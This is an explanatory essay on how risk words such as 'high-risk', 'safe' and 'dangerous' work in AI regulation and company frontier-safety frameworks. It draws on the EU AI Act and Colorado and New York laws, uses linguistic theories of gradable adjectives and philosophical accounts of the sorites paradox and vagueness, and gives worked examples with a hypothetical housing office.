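# What "high-risk" means in AI safety policy: vagueness, shifting standards and written thresholds

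## Risk words in AI policy and how their meaning can fail to be fixed

Lawmakers and AI companies grade AI systems by how dangerous they judge them to be, using ordinary words such as "high-risk", "severe", "High" and "Critical". A company's duties depend on the grade. If its system receives a high one, the company may have to test it, document it, warn the people it affects or hold back its release. Officials and company staff apply the same words at each review, often to systems that nobody had in mind when writing the definition.

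A hypothetical city housing office has a one-sentence rule on software: an AI system is high-risk if it poses a high risk of serious harm to residents, and a high-risk system needs an outside audit before anyone uses it. In 2024 the office reviews a program that ranks applicants for emergency housing and finds it high-risk. In 2026, with the wording of the rule unchanged, the office reviews another vendor's program that does the same job and finds that it is not high-risk.

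The second program may simply be better, perhaps because it makes fewer mistakes or because a caseworker checks each ranking before it counts. In that case the system has changed and the reviewers have applied the word correctly. The evidence may also differ, if the first vendor had no test results to show and the second had plenty. More worryingly, the reviewers may have changed what they asked for, flagging any program that nobody had shown to be safe in 2024 but requiring proof of harm in 2026. The standard may also have moved. By 2026 the office had seen a dozen such programs, and an error rate that once looked alarming may have come to look normal. Or someone may have changed another part of the text. An annex explaining "serious harm" might have included a week's delay in finding a family a bed, until an amendment removed the example.

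The two verdicts do not reveal which of these happened, and several may have happened at once.

### Where the words occur

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bases its requirements on a system's level of risk. According to *Risk levels*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, higher risk brings stricter regulation, while spam filters and product suggestions face few rules or none. Whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends mostly on the Act's lists of products and uses.

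Company frameworks are policies in which a developer commits to certain safeguards once a model reaches a named level, such as "High" or "Critical". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul that year to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable".

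In the United States, New York and California both require large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to publish frameworks explaining how they set thresholds for "catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Davis Polk. The two laws were less alike at first, but they now share one definition of that phrase, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. When New York's governor signed the first version in December 2025, she complained in her signing memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments followed in March 2026.

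The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) attached many duties to "high-risk" systems, including yearly impact assessments, notice to consumers and a chance to appeal an adverse decision. The legislature replaced that law in May 2026, a few weeks before it would have taken effect. Both versions are discussed below because they show which parts of a rule can change separately.

### Risk, hazard and capability

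There is little dispute about the meaning of "risk" itself. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) give the same definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as do Koessler and colleagues.

The agreement leaves open how to combine probability and severity. The simplest way is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths then counts the same as one certain death, since both give an expected toll of one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends expected harm as the basis for thresholds on misuse. But plenty of people would regard the thousand-death case as the worse risk, and the word "combination" is consistent with that view too, so two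 reviewers can accept the Act's definition in full and still rank two systems in opposite order.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, regardless of how likely or severe that harm would be. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, uses nearly the same definition. A bottle of acid is the same hazard in a locked cupboard and on a kitchen table, but the risk is very different. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* also distinguishes hazards, which are potential dangers, from incidents, where the harm is actual. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), writers on AI often treat "hazard", "risk" and "threat" as interchangeable, although the fields these terms come from do not.

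Capability means the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, under given conditions. A model that can help a chemist design a drug may also be able to help a terrorist design a toxin. That ability is a property of the model, but the risk it creates also depends on factors such as how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, whether they can get access and how well prepared society is. Koessler and colleagues therefore call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, meaning that evaluators measure it in place of risk because it is easier to measure.

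The distinction matters because many policies with "risk" in their titles grade something else. Koessler and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI used the name "risk thresholds" for limits that it had defined by what a model can do. They also note that other scholars have called the boundaries between the EU's categories risk thresholds, although likelihood and severity do not define them. Colorado's 2024 statute is an even clearer case. It classed a system as high-risk if the system "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", and it counted decisions on loans, housing, jobs and school places as consequential. A very accurate loan-scoring program and a very inaccurate one would have been equally high-risk.

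### What a level consists of

A threshold is a cut-off in a law or framework, expressed as a number or in words. Koessler and colleagues give an example of each. US aviation guidance sets the acceptable probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour, while "only proceed if risk is deemed low" is a qualitative threshold, a kind they say regulators very rarely use for risk itself. A level is a named grade, such as "high-risk" or "Critical", that triggers duties. A review is an occasion when someone decides whether a particular system meets the definition of a level. Colorado's first law, for example, would have required an impact assessment at least once a year and within ninety days of any deliberate and substantial modification.

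Every risk level has a criterion, an evidence rule and a consequence. The criterion is what a system must be or do to fall under the level. The evidence rule, which may be unwritten, sets how much proof reviewers need before they declare the level. The consequence is what someone must do once the level is declared. People who disagree about whether a level has become stricter are sometimes thinking of different parts.

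Colorado changed its criterion in 2026. The law now covers technology that processes personal data and that developers or deployers use to "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official page for the new act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new act no longer uses the phrase "high-risk", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Legal services were on the 2024 list of consequential decisions but are missing from the legislature's summary of the new act, so a program that sets the price of legal help could have met the old criterion but, going by the summary, falls outside the new one.

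The same bill also changed the consequences of meeting the criterion. It removed the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement that deployers run a risk management program, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. It also removed annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports. Duties of disclosure and record-keeping remain, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A program that decides who gets a mortgage meets the criterion in both the old and new laws, but its owner has fewer duties under the new one.

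A change in the evidence rule can change a model's rating even when the criterion stays the same. Suppose a company declares a model "High" for biological misuse once tests show that it gives real help to someone building a weapon, then amends its policy to declare the level whenever tests cannot rule out such help. A model with middling or inconclusive results would move from below "High" to "High". Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that several developers report evaluations that "no longer rule out" high biological misuse risks. This is a weaker claim than saying the evaluations found such risks, and a reader who misses the difference will think the developers have demonstrated more than they have.

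These parts also affect each other. An expensive consequence gives a company a reason to conclude that its system does not meet the criterion. Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to set thresholds in advance, since companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that whatever risk they found was acceptable. But they concede that a fixed threshold increases the incentive to produce a low risk estimate. The dispute may then shift from where the threshold should be to how the risk is measured.

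### Four ways for a meaning to be unfixed

A word is ambiguous when it has separate meanings and the sentence doesn't make clear which one applies. "Bat", for example, can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. In AI policy, "systemic risk" is ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what AI can do. The AI Act uses it for a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These meanings are nearly opposite, and Bengio and colleagues warn about the clash in their glossary. In principle, a writer can easily remove the ambiguity by picking one meaning and stating it.

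Vagueness is easy to confuse with generality. A general word has one meaning that covers many different things. "Sibling," for example, covers both brothers and sisters, but nobody has trouble counting someone's siblings. Colorado's old term "high-risk" was general in this way because it covered both software for school enrolment and software for setting insurance terms. A critic might reasonably complain that one set of duties cannot suit both, but that complaint is about the term's breadth, and sharper boundaries would not address it.

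A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings", whose truth can remain unclear even after a full count. "Tall" is vague in the same way. It can be read as "of a height greater than *t*", but nothing in the language sets a value for *t*, so a man of 180 cm is a borderline case. The entry classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity because a vague word also has many possible precise readings. Most philosophers and linguists separate the two, and the distinction is useful in policy. A drafter can choose between the two meanings of "bat", but the possible readings of "tall" shade into each other, and choosing 185 cm over 186 requires a reason that the dictionary doesn't supply.

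Legislators have tried to define vague words with other vague words. In the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, a "significant risk" was a risk "that is significant as a result of" its severity, intensity, probability and duration, along with whom it can affect. This definition lists factors for a reviewer to consider but sets no level at which a risk becomes significant, and the definitions in the final Act omit the term. Google's 2018 AI principles had a similar problem. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. Koessler and colleagues call that a threshold, "albeit a very vague one".

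Finally, a word or phrase is context-dependent if what it applies to changes from one situation to another. It can be context-dependent without being vague. "The tallest person in the room" picks out different people in different rooms, but it is usually clear who that person is. The AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities" is also context-dependent, because a model has such capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. A model might meet that definition in 2025 but not in 2027 because better models had come out, even if neither the model nor the text had changed. Many words are both vague and context-dependent. Who counts as "old" depends on whether a sixteen-year-old or a fifty-year-old is judging, and neither could name the exact age at which old age starts. "High" is also both, since something is high only by comparison with other things.

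### Revision and drift

A revision is an announced change to a written definition. Colorado's is easy to trace. The state senate approved the final text 34 to 1 on May 12, 2026, the governor signed it two days later, and anyone can compare the two statutes.

Other revisions are easy to miss. A 2023 UK government text defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models". The version that companies agreed to in Seoul the next year replaced "today's" with "the" and was otherwise identical. Koessler and colleagues note the difference in a footnote and take the new wording to imply that the frontier moves as models improve. They are probably right, although "today's" never fixed the date very firmly. Bengio and colleagues still measure frontier AI against "today's most advanced AI" in their 2026 glossary, and a reader in 2028 may not know whether "today" means 2026 or the time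 of reading.

Drift occurs when people change which cases they apply a word to while its written definition stays the same. Drift is not an error when the definition provides for it, as with the Act's high-impact capabilities. Nobody provided for it in the housing office. If the reviewers got used to a certain rate of mistakes, or quietly began to demand proof of harm, "high-risk" came to cover fewer programs without anyone deciding that it should. Amending the annex would be a dated revision, and improving the program would be neither revision nor drift.

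Comparing the 2024 rulebook with the 2026 one will not reveal drift, because drift leaves no written record. The office could instead give its current reviewers the 2024 file, with the same program and test results, and ask them to judge it under the 2024 text. If they now clear the program and cannot point to anything relevant learned since 2024, their application of the rule has drifted.

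## What "high" adds to "risk": scales, comparison classes and standards

Suppose the housing office runs that check, and its current reviewers clear the program that their predecessors flagged. A reviewer might defend the result by saying that the program's risk isn't high. The rule doesn't contradict this, because a risk is high only by some standard, and the rule doesn't give one. Linguists have long studied where such standards come from, mostly with low-stakes examples such as tall people and expensive cars.

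### Degrees and standards

"High", "tall" and "expensive" are gradable adjectives, which apply to a greater or lesser degree. They have comparatives, such as "higher", and combine with "very", unlike "atomic" in "atomic bomb". *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally 2005) sets out the degree analysis, in which a gradable adjective relates a thing to a degree on a scale. A scale consists of a set of degrees, an order on them and the dimension they measure, such as height or cost. "Tall" and "short" use the same degrees of height in opposite orders.

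Whether something was expensive depends on its cost and on a standard. The standard depends in turn on a comparison class, the set of things against which the speaker is judging. Kennedy and McNally's example is the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission. "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive" is false in a conversation about space missions but true in one about things named Pathfinder, which include compasses and mountain bikes.

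For risk, the analysis gives this rule:

"x is high-risk" is true in context c when risk(x) ≥ s(c).

Here risk(x) is the degree of risk that system x poses, and s(c) is the standard in context c. Kennedy and McNally require the degree to exceed the standard, not just reach it, but this matters only for a system whose risk exactly equals the standard.

In the housing office's case, a better program would lower risk(x), while reviewers who had got used to mistakes would apply a higher s(c).

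The word "risk" excludes few programs, because almost any program poses some risk of harm. Most programs are exempt from the audit only because of the word "high", which contributes the standard s(c).

### Sorting without degrees

Some linguists avoid degrees. Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, objected that using degrees reverses the order of explanation. English builds "taller" out of "tall", so he thought the meaning of "taller" should come from the meaning of "tall". The degree analysis instead makes plain "tall" the more complicated word by adding a hidden reference to a standard, although the plain form is simpler in a wide variety of languages. Klein also found the analysis circular. Max Cresswell, the degree theorist he discusses, had defined Bill's degree of height as the set of all things neither taller nor less tall than Bill, so anyone using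 the definition must already understand "taller".

In Klein's account, a plain adjective such as "tall" divides a comparison class, for example a group of people, into those who are tall, those who are not and perhaps some who are hard to place. Bill is taller than Tom if there is at least one group in which Bill counts as tall and Tom does not. Klein imagines someone sorting two blocks into tall and short, then sorting again after several taller blocks are added. The taller block of the original pair now counts as short. Klein denies that the first judgement was wrong, because it was about a different set.

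In defense of degrees, Kennedy and McNally note that Mandarin does mark the plain form, which weakens the argument from other languages. Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, justify scales partly by pointing to phrases such as "two meters tall", where the speaker names a degree.

A policy writer doesn't have to settle this dispute, but the two accounts fit different kinds of review. The degree analysis fits a review in which someone has estimated risk in units, such as deaths per year. Klein's fits the more common case, in which nobody has a trustworthy estimate but reviewers can still divide twenty programs into the more and the less worrying. That may be good enough for one year's audits, but it leaves the next year's reviewers without a number to reuse. To apply the old standard to a twenty-first program, they have to go back to the files on the first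 twenty.

Someone watching jockeys weigh in before a race may truthfully call one of them tall. Klein argued that "tall" in that context is neither true nor false of a basketball player, who is outside the comparison class. Similarly, if reviewers compare chatbots only with other chatbots, they have not judged a program that controls a dam, so its absence from their high-risk list does not mean they cleared it.

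The comparison class can change even within a sentence. A shopper who points to an armchair and then a sofa and says "this is comfortable, and that is too" may mean that the first is comfortable for a chair and the second is comfortable for a sofa. Similarly, officials who call both a tenant-screening program and a chatbot high-risk may have compared each with others of its own kind. If so, the shared label is no evidence that the two are about equally risky.

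### A standard that rises with the average

Suppose the housing office estimates the expected harm of its five programs, measured in households wrongly refused a home per year, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The reviewers count a program as high-risk if its expected harm is at least twice the mean. The mean is 4, so the standard is 8 and only the last program is high-risk.

If every harm grows tenfold, perhaps because the city now puts ten times as many applications through the same programs, the mean becomes 40 and the standard 80. Again only the last program is high-risk, although the number of wrongly refused households has risen from 20 to 200. The least harmful program now does as much damage as the program the reviewers first flagged did, but it is far below the standard.

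Under this method, a program is high-risk when risk(x) ≥ 2 × mean. Multiplying every harm by ten multiplies both sides by ten, so the same programs remain high-risk. At most two of the five programs can be high-risk, however bad they all get. If three had at least twice the mean, their risks would add up to at least six times the mean, but the risks of all five add up to only five times the mean.

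Changes in the comparison class also matter. The next table includes two more cases. In one, the office buys a much worse program, and in the other, it starts counting five harmless spam filters among its programs.

| Case | Expected harms | Mean | Standard | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Every harm multiplied by ten | 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
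| First review plus one much worse program | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 40 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| First review plus five harmless programs | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 and 10 |

The ratings change in the third and fourth cases, although the programs do not. In the third, the program with an expected harm of 10 loses its high rating because something worse has been added to the comparison class. In the fourth, the program with an expected harm of 4 gains a high rating because spam filters have been added.

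Real reviewers seldom calculate a mean, but those who ask whether a program is unusually bad are doing something similar. That question is useful for some purposes. An office that can do only one audit a year, for example, should probably audit the worst program. But the comparison cannot show whether any of the programs is fit for use. A fixed standard of 8 would have flagged all five after the tenfold increase. The standard instead drifted upward, and nobody authorised that change unless the written rule tells reviewers to compare each program with the others now in use.

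### "High", "dangerous" and "safe"

Some gradable adjectives don't need a comparison class. Kennedy and McNally call adjectives such as "tall" and "expensive" relative because their standard comes from the context. They call adjectives such as "wet" and "straight" absolute because their standard is at an end of the scale. "Wet" has a minimum standard, since hands are wet if there is any water on them, and "straight" has a maximum standard, since a rod is straight only if it has no bend.

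Several tests separate the two kinds. "Sam is not tall, but his height is normal for his age" makes sense, whereas "My hands are not wet, but there is some water on them" is a contradiction. If the floor is wetter than the countertop, then the floor is wet, but one rod can be longer than another without either being long. Words such as "completely" are another test, because they normally require a scale with an end. A glass can be completely full, but nobody is completely tall. (People do sometimes use "completely" to mean "very", as in "completely fascinated", and the test does not cover that use.)

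By these tests, "high" is relative. One system's risk can be higher than another's when both are low, and a risk can be neither high nor low. "Completely high" sounds odd. "Completely low" does too, which is more surprising because expected harm cannot go below zero. Kennedy and McNally discuss the same puzzle for cost. Prices also have a natural floor, but they argue from how such modifiers behave that "expensive" and its opposite use a scale without ends. So "low-risk" does not mean free of risk, and a system can be low-risk just because the others are worse.

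"Safe" works differently. In one of Kennedy and McNally's examples, a treatment can be completely safe but not, in the same sense, completely dangerous. Rotstein and Winter call "safe" a total adjective, meaning roughly that it describes the absence of something, and "dangerous" a partial adjective, which describes its presence. "Almost safe" and "slightly dangerous" sound natural, while "almost dangerous" and "slightly safe" sound odd unless the context is unusual.

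The zero point for "safe" can also depend on context, so the word may not mean the same thing everywhere. Rotstein and Winter discuss a knife that is clean enough for a kitchen but not for surgery. In their account, something is safe when it has no danger of the kind that matters in the situation. Kennedy and McNally instead treat such cases as loose talk. On their view, someone who calls a theatre empty when a handful of seats are taken is saying something strictly false but close enough to the truth.

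The difference could matter in a dispute over a safety requirement. Suppose a vendor certifies as safe a program that wrongly refuses one household in a hundred years. On the loose-talk view, the certificate is false, and the vendor's defence is that nobody would mind. On Rotstein and Winter's view, the certificate may be true, but only if someone has decided that this error rate doesn't matter. A drafter who uses "safe" should say who makes that decision.

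"Dangerous" is the hardest of the three words to classify. Kennedy and McNally hold that an adjective whose scale has an end usually takes its standard from that end, which would make anything with a trace of danger dangerous. Rotstein and Winter accept this only as a default, and allow the standard for a partial adjective such as "dangerous" to fall anywhere on the scale. For example, they call a road almost dangerous when it has many bumps and is certainly not safe, but a careful driver could cope with it. Their view seems closer to ordinary usage. Few people would conclude that stairs are dangerous because they are more dangerous than a lift, though this would follow if "dangerous" worked like "wet".

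If the housing office bans dangerous programs, it can keep a program that, like the bumpy road, is neither safe nor dangerous. If it permits only safe programs, it has to drop that program. The two rules differ on every system in the middle, even though they look equivalent. With "high-risk", the verdict also depends on which other programs the reviewers have in mind. In the five-program example, every program causes some harm both before and after the tenfold increase. None is ever safe in the strict sense, and a reviewer who treats any harm as danger would call all five dangerous both times. Only "high" picks out one program each time, because its standard shifts with the programs being compared.

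The words also differ in how they apply to something with many parts. Rotstein and Winter report the linguist Youngeun Yoon's observation that the answer to "Are the toys dirty?" can be yes when only some of the toys are dirty, but the answer to "Are the toys clean?" is yes only if all of them are. Similarly, one bad use may be enough to make an AI system dangerous, while calling the system safe is a claim about all its uses.

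Rotstein and Winter judge that a road that is safe except for some very dangerous curves is not dangerous. A vendor who describes a program as safe except for applicants with disabilities therefore suggests that the program as a whole isn't dangerous. It may still be very dangerous for those applicants, but reviewers can't record that under a rule that requires one verdict per system.

### When risk has more than one dimension

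So far risk(x) has been a single number. But risk combines probability and severity, and severity covers things as different as death, injury and losing a home. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that words such as "intelligent" leave open which qualities count and how to combine them, as well as where the boundary falls. It credits the philosophers Arthur Burks and William Alston with early accounts of this kind of vagueness, which Burks called "combination vagueness".

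Klein illustrates the problem with "clever". Suppose Sue is better with numbers and Dick is better with people. If these are the only relevant abilities and there is no accepted way to weigh one against the other, Klein concludes that "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is neither true nor false. It becomes true if the speakers agree that only skill with numbers matters, and false if they agree that only skill with people does.

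Frank Heny objected that a speaker cannot use two criteria for one adjective within a single sentence. Klein replied that someone can say that Sue is clever and so is Dick, "but in two different respects". The reply is convincing. An official might likewise call two systems high-risk, one because it fails often and the other because a failure would be terrible.

Klein distinguishes this indeterminacy about criteria from the gradual boundary of a word like "tall". The criteria have to be settled first, because until someone has decided what to measure and how to combine the measurements, there is no single scale to set a standard on. Ordinary comparisons need a shared scale too. As Kennedy and McNally observe, a man can be as wide as he is tall, since both are lengths, but it makes little sense to call him as wide as he is punctual. Probability and severity are also on different scales.

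Suppose system A has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10 people, and system B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing 1,000,000 people. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 0.1 expected deaths a year for A and 1 for B, so B is ten times as risky. If only the chance of a fatal accident matters, A is 10,000 times as risky, and if only the size of the accident matters, B is 100,000 times as risky.

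Intermediate weightings are also possible, such as scoring each system as p × N^w, where p is the yearly probability of an accident, N is the number of deaths and w is a weight on severity. When w is 1, the score is the expected number of deaths per year. When w is less than 1, each further death in an accident adds less to the score than the one before, and when w is more than 1, it adds more.

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Riskier system |
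|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.001 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.063 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | B |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 16 | B |

The ranking reverses at w = 0.8. An official might set w above 1 because losing a million people at once could destroy the institutions that survivors depend on. Another might give less weight to B because nobody can reliably estimate a one-in-a-million chance. These are arguments about values and evidence, and the meaning of "risk" doesn't settle them.

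Some comparisons don't depend on the weighting. System C, with a 1 in 50 chance each year of killing 20 people, is worse than A in both respects, so C is riskier than A for any positive w. Reviewers who haven't agreed on a weight can therefore still rank many systems. They may disagree about pairs like A and B, where the system more likely to kill people would kill fewer of them.

A reviewer could also set separate standards for probability and severity instead of using a formula. Suppose that a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 counts as high and that 1,000 deaths count as severe. System A then meets only the probability standard, and system B meets only the severity standard. If a high-risk system must meet both standards, neither system is high-risk, but if one is enough, both are. The term "high-risk" doesn't specify whether one standard is enough, but the rule's author could do so by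 joining the standards with "and" or "or".

A change in how reviewers combine the dimensions can easily be mistaken for a change in the standard. Suppose reviewers call a system high-risk if it causes at least half an expected death a year, and they flag B and clear A. Two years later, a new team asks whether the yearly chance of any death is at least 1 in 1,000, and it flags A and clears B. The new team is using a different scale, and raising or lowering the old threshold could not have produced its verdicts. But someone comparing the two lists might conclude that the office has become stricter about A and more lenient about B.

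## Borderline cases and standards that move with context

Reviewers can agree on which harms to count, how to weigh probability against severity and which other systems to compare a model with, and still disagree about whether its risk is high, because nobody has told them where "high" begins. The ancient sorites paradox gives reason to doubt that common sense can fill that gap.

### A hundred small steps

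Suppose a developer has a model on the market, model 0, and then makes 100 further releases, each 2% riskier than the one before. A review panel knows the exact risk of every model, so nobody disputes the numbers. The panel also agrees that model 0 is not high-risk and that model 100 is. But consider this argument:

1. Model 0 is not high-risk.
2. If a model is not high-risk, then the next model, which is only 2% riskier, is not high-risk either.
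3. Therefore, model 100 is not high-risk.

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 can reach line 3 by applying line 2 a hundred times. But the risk doubles about every 35 releases, so model 100 is about 7.2 times as risky as model 0 (1.02^100 ≈ 7.2).

This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it is usually credited to Eubulides, a fourth-century BC philosopher. In the classic version, one grain of wheat is not a heap and adding one grain never makes a heap, so a million grains are not a heap.

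The argument also works in reverse. If line 2 is true, a high-risk model can never directly follow one that isn't, so the model before a high-risk one must be high-risk too. Starting from model 100, the panel can then prove that model 0 is high-risk. A developer and a campaigner could use the same premise to reach opposite conclusions by starting from opposite ends.

Philosophers call a word tolerant if a small enough difference never affects whether it applies, so line 2 can be called the tolerance premise. A numerical threshold makes this premise false. If the policy defined "high-risk" as at least three times the risk of model 0, model 56 (3.03 times) would be high-risk but model 55 (2.97 times) would not. People might find that threshold arbitrary, but it would not create a paradox. The paradox arises when the policy uses the word "high-risk" without specifying a threshold.

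In conversation, people can decline to classify a borderline case. *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* describes a series of 100 bottles whose prices change gradually, and allows a competent speaker who is asked whether a borderline bottle is expensive to answer yes, answer no or decline to answer. Officials can seldom decline. Soames (2010) observes in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation* that someone has to decide borderline cases in law, and that tossing a coin won't do when the matter is important. A panel that reviews the models in order must therefore switch from "not high-risk" to "high-risk" somewhere, and it will treat two nearly identical models differently wherever it switches.

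### Hidden boundaries, undecided boundaries and degrees of truth

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think the tolerance premise is false because "high-risk" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. Somewhere in the series, a model that isn't high-risk comes just before one that is. Williamson holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody can know all the facts about use or work out the boundary from them. A borderline model is therefore either high-risk or not, and a reviewer who classifies it correctly has been lucky. If two reviewers disagree about model 50, one of them is wrong, and no further test of the model will reveal which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even supporters admit this is hard to believe. If use fixes the boundary, even a sharp boundary can move as use changes over the years.

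Supervaluationists, following a 1975 paper by Kit Fine, think that the meaning of a vague word is incomplete and can be completed in many acceptable ways. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable completion, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose it would be acceptable to count any model from 40 to 60 as the first high-risk one. Then model 30 is not high-risk, model 80 is, and "model 50 is high-risk" is neither true nor false. The tolerance premise is false on this view, because every acceptable completion puts a boundary somewhere. But no one can truthfully say where the boundary is, because its location varies between completions. Critics object that "some model is the first high-risk one" is then true even though it is not true of any particular model that it is the first. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular model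 of which this is true, and they deny that there is one.

Degree theorists hold that a sentence can be partly true. Suppose "this model is not high-risk" is completely true of model 40, loses 0.05 of its truth with each release, and is completely false of model 60. Under a standard rule that goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if-then" sentence is false only to the extent that its second half is less true than its first. Each step from model 40 to model 60 is then true to degree 0.95. That would explain both why the tolerance premise is so tempting and why it fails, since twenty losses of 0.05 add up to 1. Degree theorists still have to explain where the numbers come from. And even if a panel knew that "model 50 is high-risk" was exactly half true, it would still have to decide whether to require an audit.

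### Borderline cases of "borderline"

Model 40 was a convenient but arbitrary place to start the borderline cases, since model 39 is only 2% less risky. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "borderline case" has borderline cases, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Someone who replaces the sharp line between "high-risk" and "not high-risk" with a borderline region has to explain where that region starts and stops, and a further category for doubtful members of the region would need limits of its own.

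A panel that creates a "needs more study" level for difficult models has the same problem. A developer whose model falls near the bottom of that level can argue that it is only 2% riskier than one that needed no study, and can repeat the argument for the next release. The extra level replaces one vague boundary with two, but it may still be useful because a mistake at either boundary does less harm than a mistake between a ban and full approval.

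Epistemicists already accept one hidden boundary, so they can easily accept more. Among their opponents, Michael Tye describes the categories in language that is itself vague, so he has no exact number of them to defend. Crispin Wright regards higher-order vagueness as an illusion.

### Why no step seems to matter

Delia Graff (2000), who later published as Delia Graff Fara, objects in *Shifting Sands* that Fine and Williamson don't explain why the tolerance premise looks true if it is false. An undiscoverable boundary would explain why people can't locate it, but not why they feel sure, looking at any particular pair of neighbours, that the boundary is somewhere else.

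Contextualists answer that the boundary moves. In terms of the degree analysis, they think the standard s(c) can change during a review even if the comparison class of models stays the same.

Fixing the comparison class doesn't make a word precise. Åkerman (2012), in *Contextualist theories of vagueness*, points out that "tall relative to the class of professional American basketball players in 2010" is still vague. Conversely, "above the average height of the group" varies with the group but has no borderline cases. The housing office's method of flagging programs with at least twice the mean harm also set an exact standard at any given moment, even though that standard drifted upward.

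Graff doubts that comparison classes work through averages. If all the tallest basketball players died in an accident, the tallest survivor would not immediately become tall for a basketball player, because what is typical of a kind doesn't depend only on its present members. If she is right, withdrawing the three worst programs from the market would not automatically make the fourth one high-risk. Reviewers who called it high-risk just because the mean had fallen would be using "high" in an unusual way.

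She also gives an example in which the standard changes but the comparison class stays the same. A casting agent looking for someone to play Yul Brynner, who was completely hairless, tells an actor with a little hair that he isn't bald. The next day, when she is casting Mikhail Gorbachev, she tells the same actor that at least he's bald. The agent means "bald for a man" both times. Similarly, a panel might refuse to call a model high-risk when choosing what to ban, then call it high-risk when choosing what to audit.

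### Verdicts as precedents

Hans Kamp proposed the first contextualist theory of vagueness in 1981. In his theory, a context is a set of sentences that the participants in a conversation have accepted. Once they have accepted that model 40 is not high-risk, "model 41 is not high-risk" is true in their context, because the two models are so similar. Kamp therefore counts each step of the sorites argument as true. But he counts the general premise as false, because adding it to the accepted sentences would make some model both high-risk and not high-risk.

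In Kamp's theory, new verdicts shift the standard, but only as far as it can move without contradiction. A panel that works upward will clear model after model, raising the standard slightly each time, until the next clearance would contradict something it has already accepted, such as the verdict that model 100 is high-risk. By then it may have cleared some very risky models. The theory also requires an unusual logic in which a general claim can be false even though every instance of it is true. Graff sympathises with Kamp's aim but considers this change to logic too radical.

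Soames's 1999 theory gives speakers more freedom. It holds that the rules of the language settle only the clear cases, and speakers may settle the rest as they go. In Åkerman's illustration, if someone asserts that Fred is tall and the others accept it, then Floyd, who is very slightly shorter, counts as tall too. Likewise, a panel that explicitly clears model 45 has cleared model 46, but not yet model 60, which isn't similar enough to model 45.

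If the panel keeps issuing explicit verdicts, each clearance will extend to the next model. But Soames's panel can stop this at any point in the borderline region by declaring a model high-risk. That verdict sets a new standard, under which the models just below it also count as high-risk. The clear cases limit how far the standard can move, and the latest accepted verdict determines where it falls within those limits.

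Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, likewise holds that a competent speaker can sometimes judge a borderline case either way, even when the comparison class is fixed. But he adds that within one context, nobody can competently judge two nearly identical things differently. Suppose the panel clears every model up to 54 and then declares model 55 high-risk. Models 54 and 55 are nearly identical, so the panel must remove the clearance of 54 from the record. It probably also has to remove the clearances of 53 and 52, and of any other models too similar to 55 to treat differently.

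In Shapiro's account, the panel can make this retraction without admitting error, because its clearance of model 54 was true by the standard in force at the time, which has since changed. The comparison class and the examples that everyone regards as clear limit how far the standard can move, and the panel's record fixes it within those limits. If the panel worked back down from model 55, it would keep saying "high-risk" for a while before switching again, probably at a different model from before.

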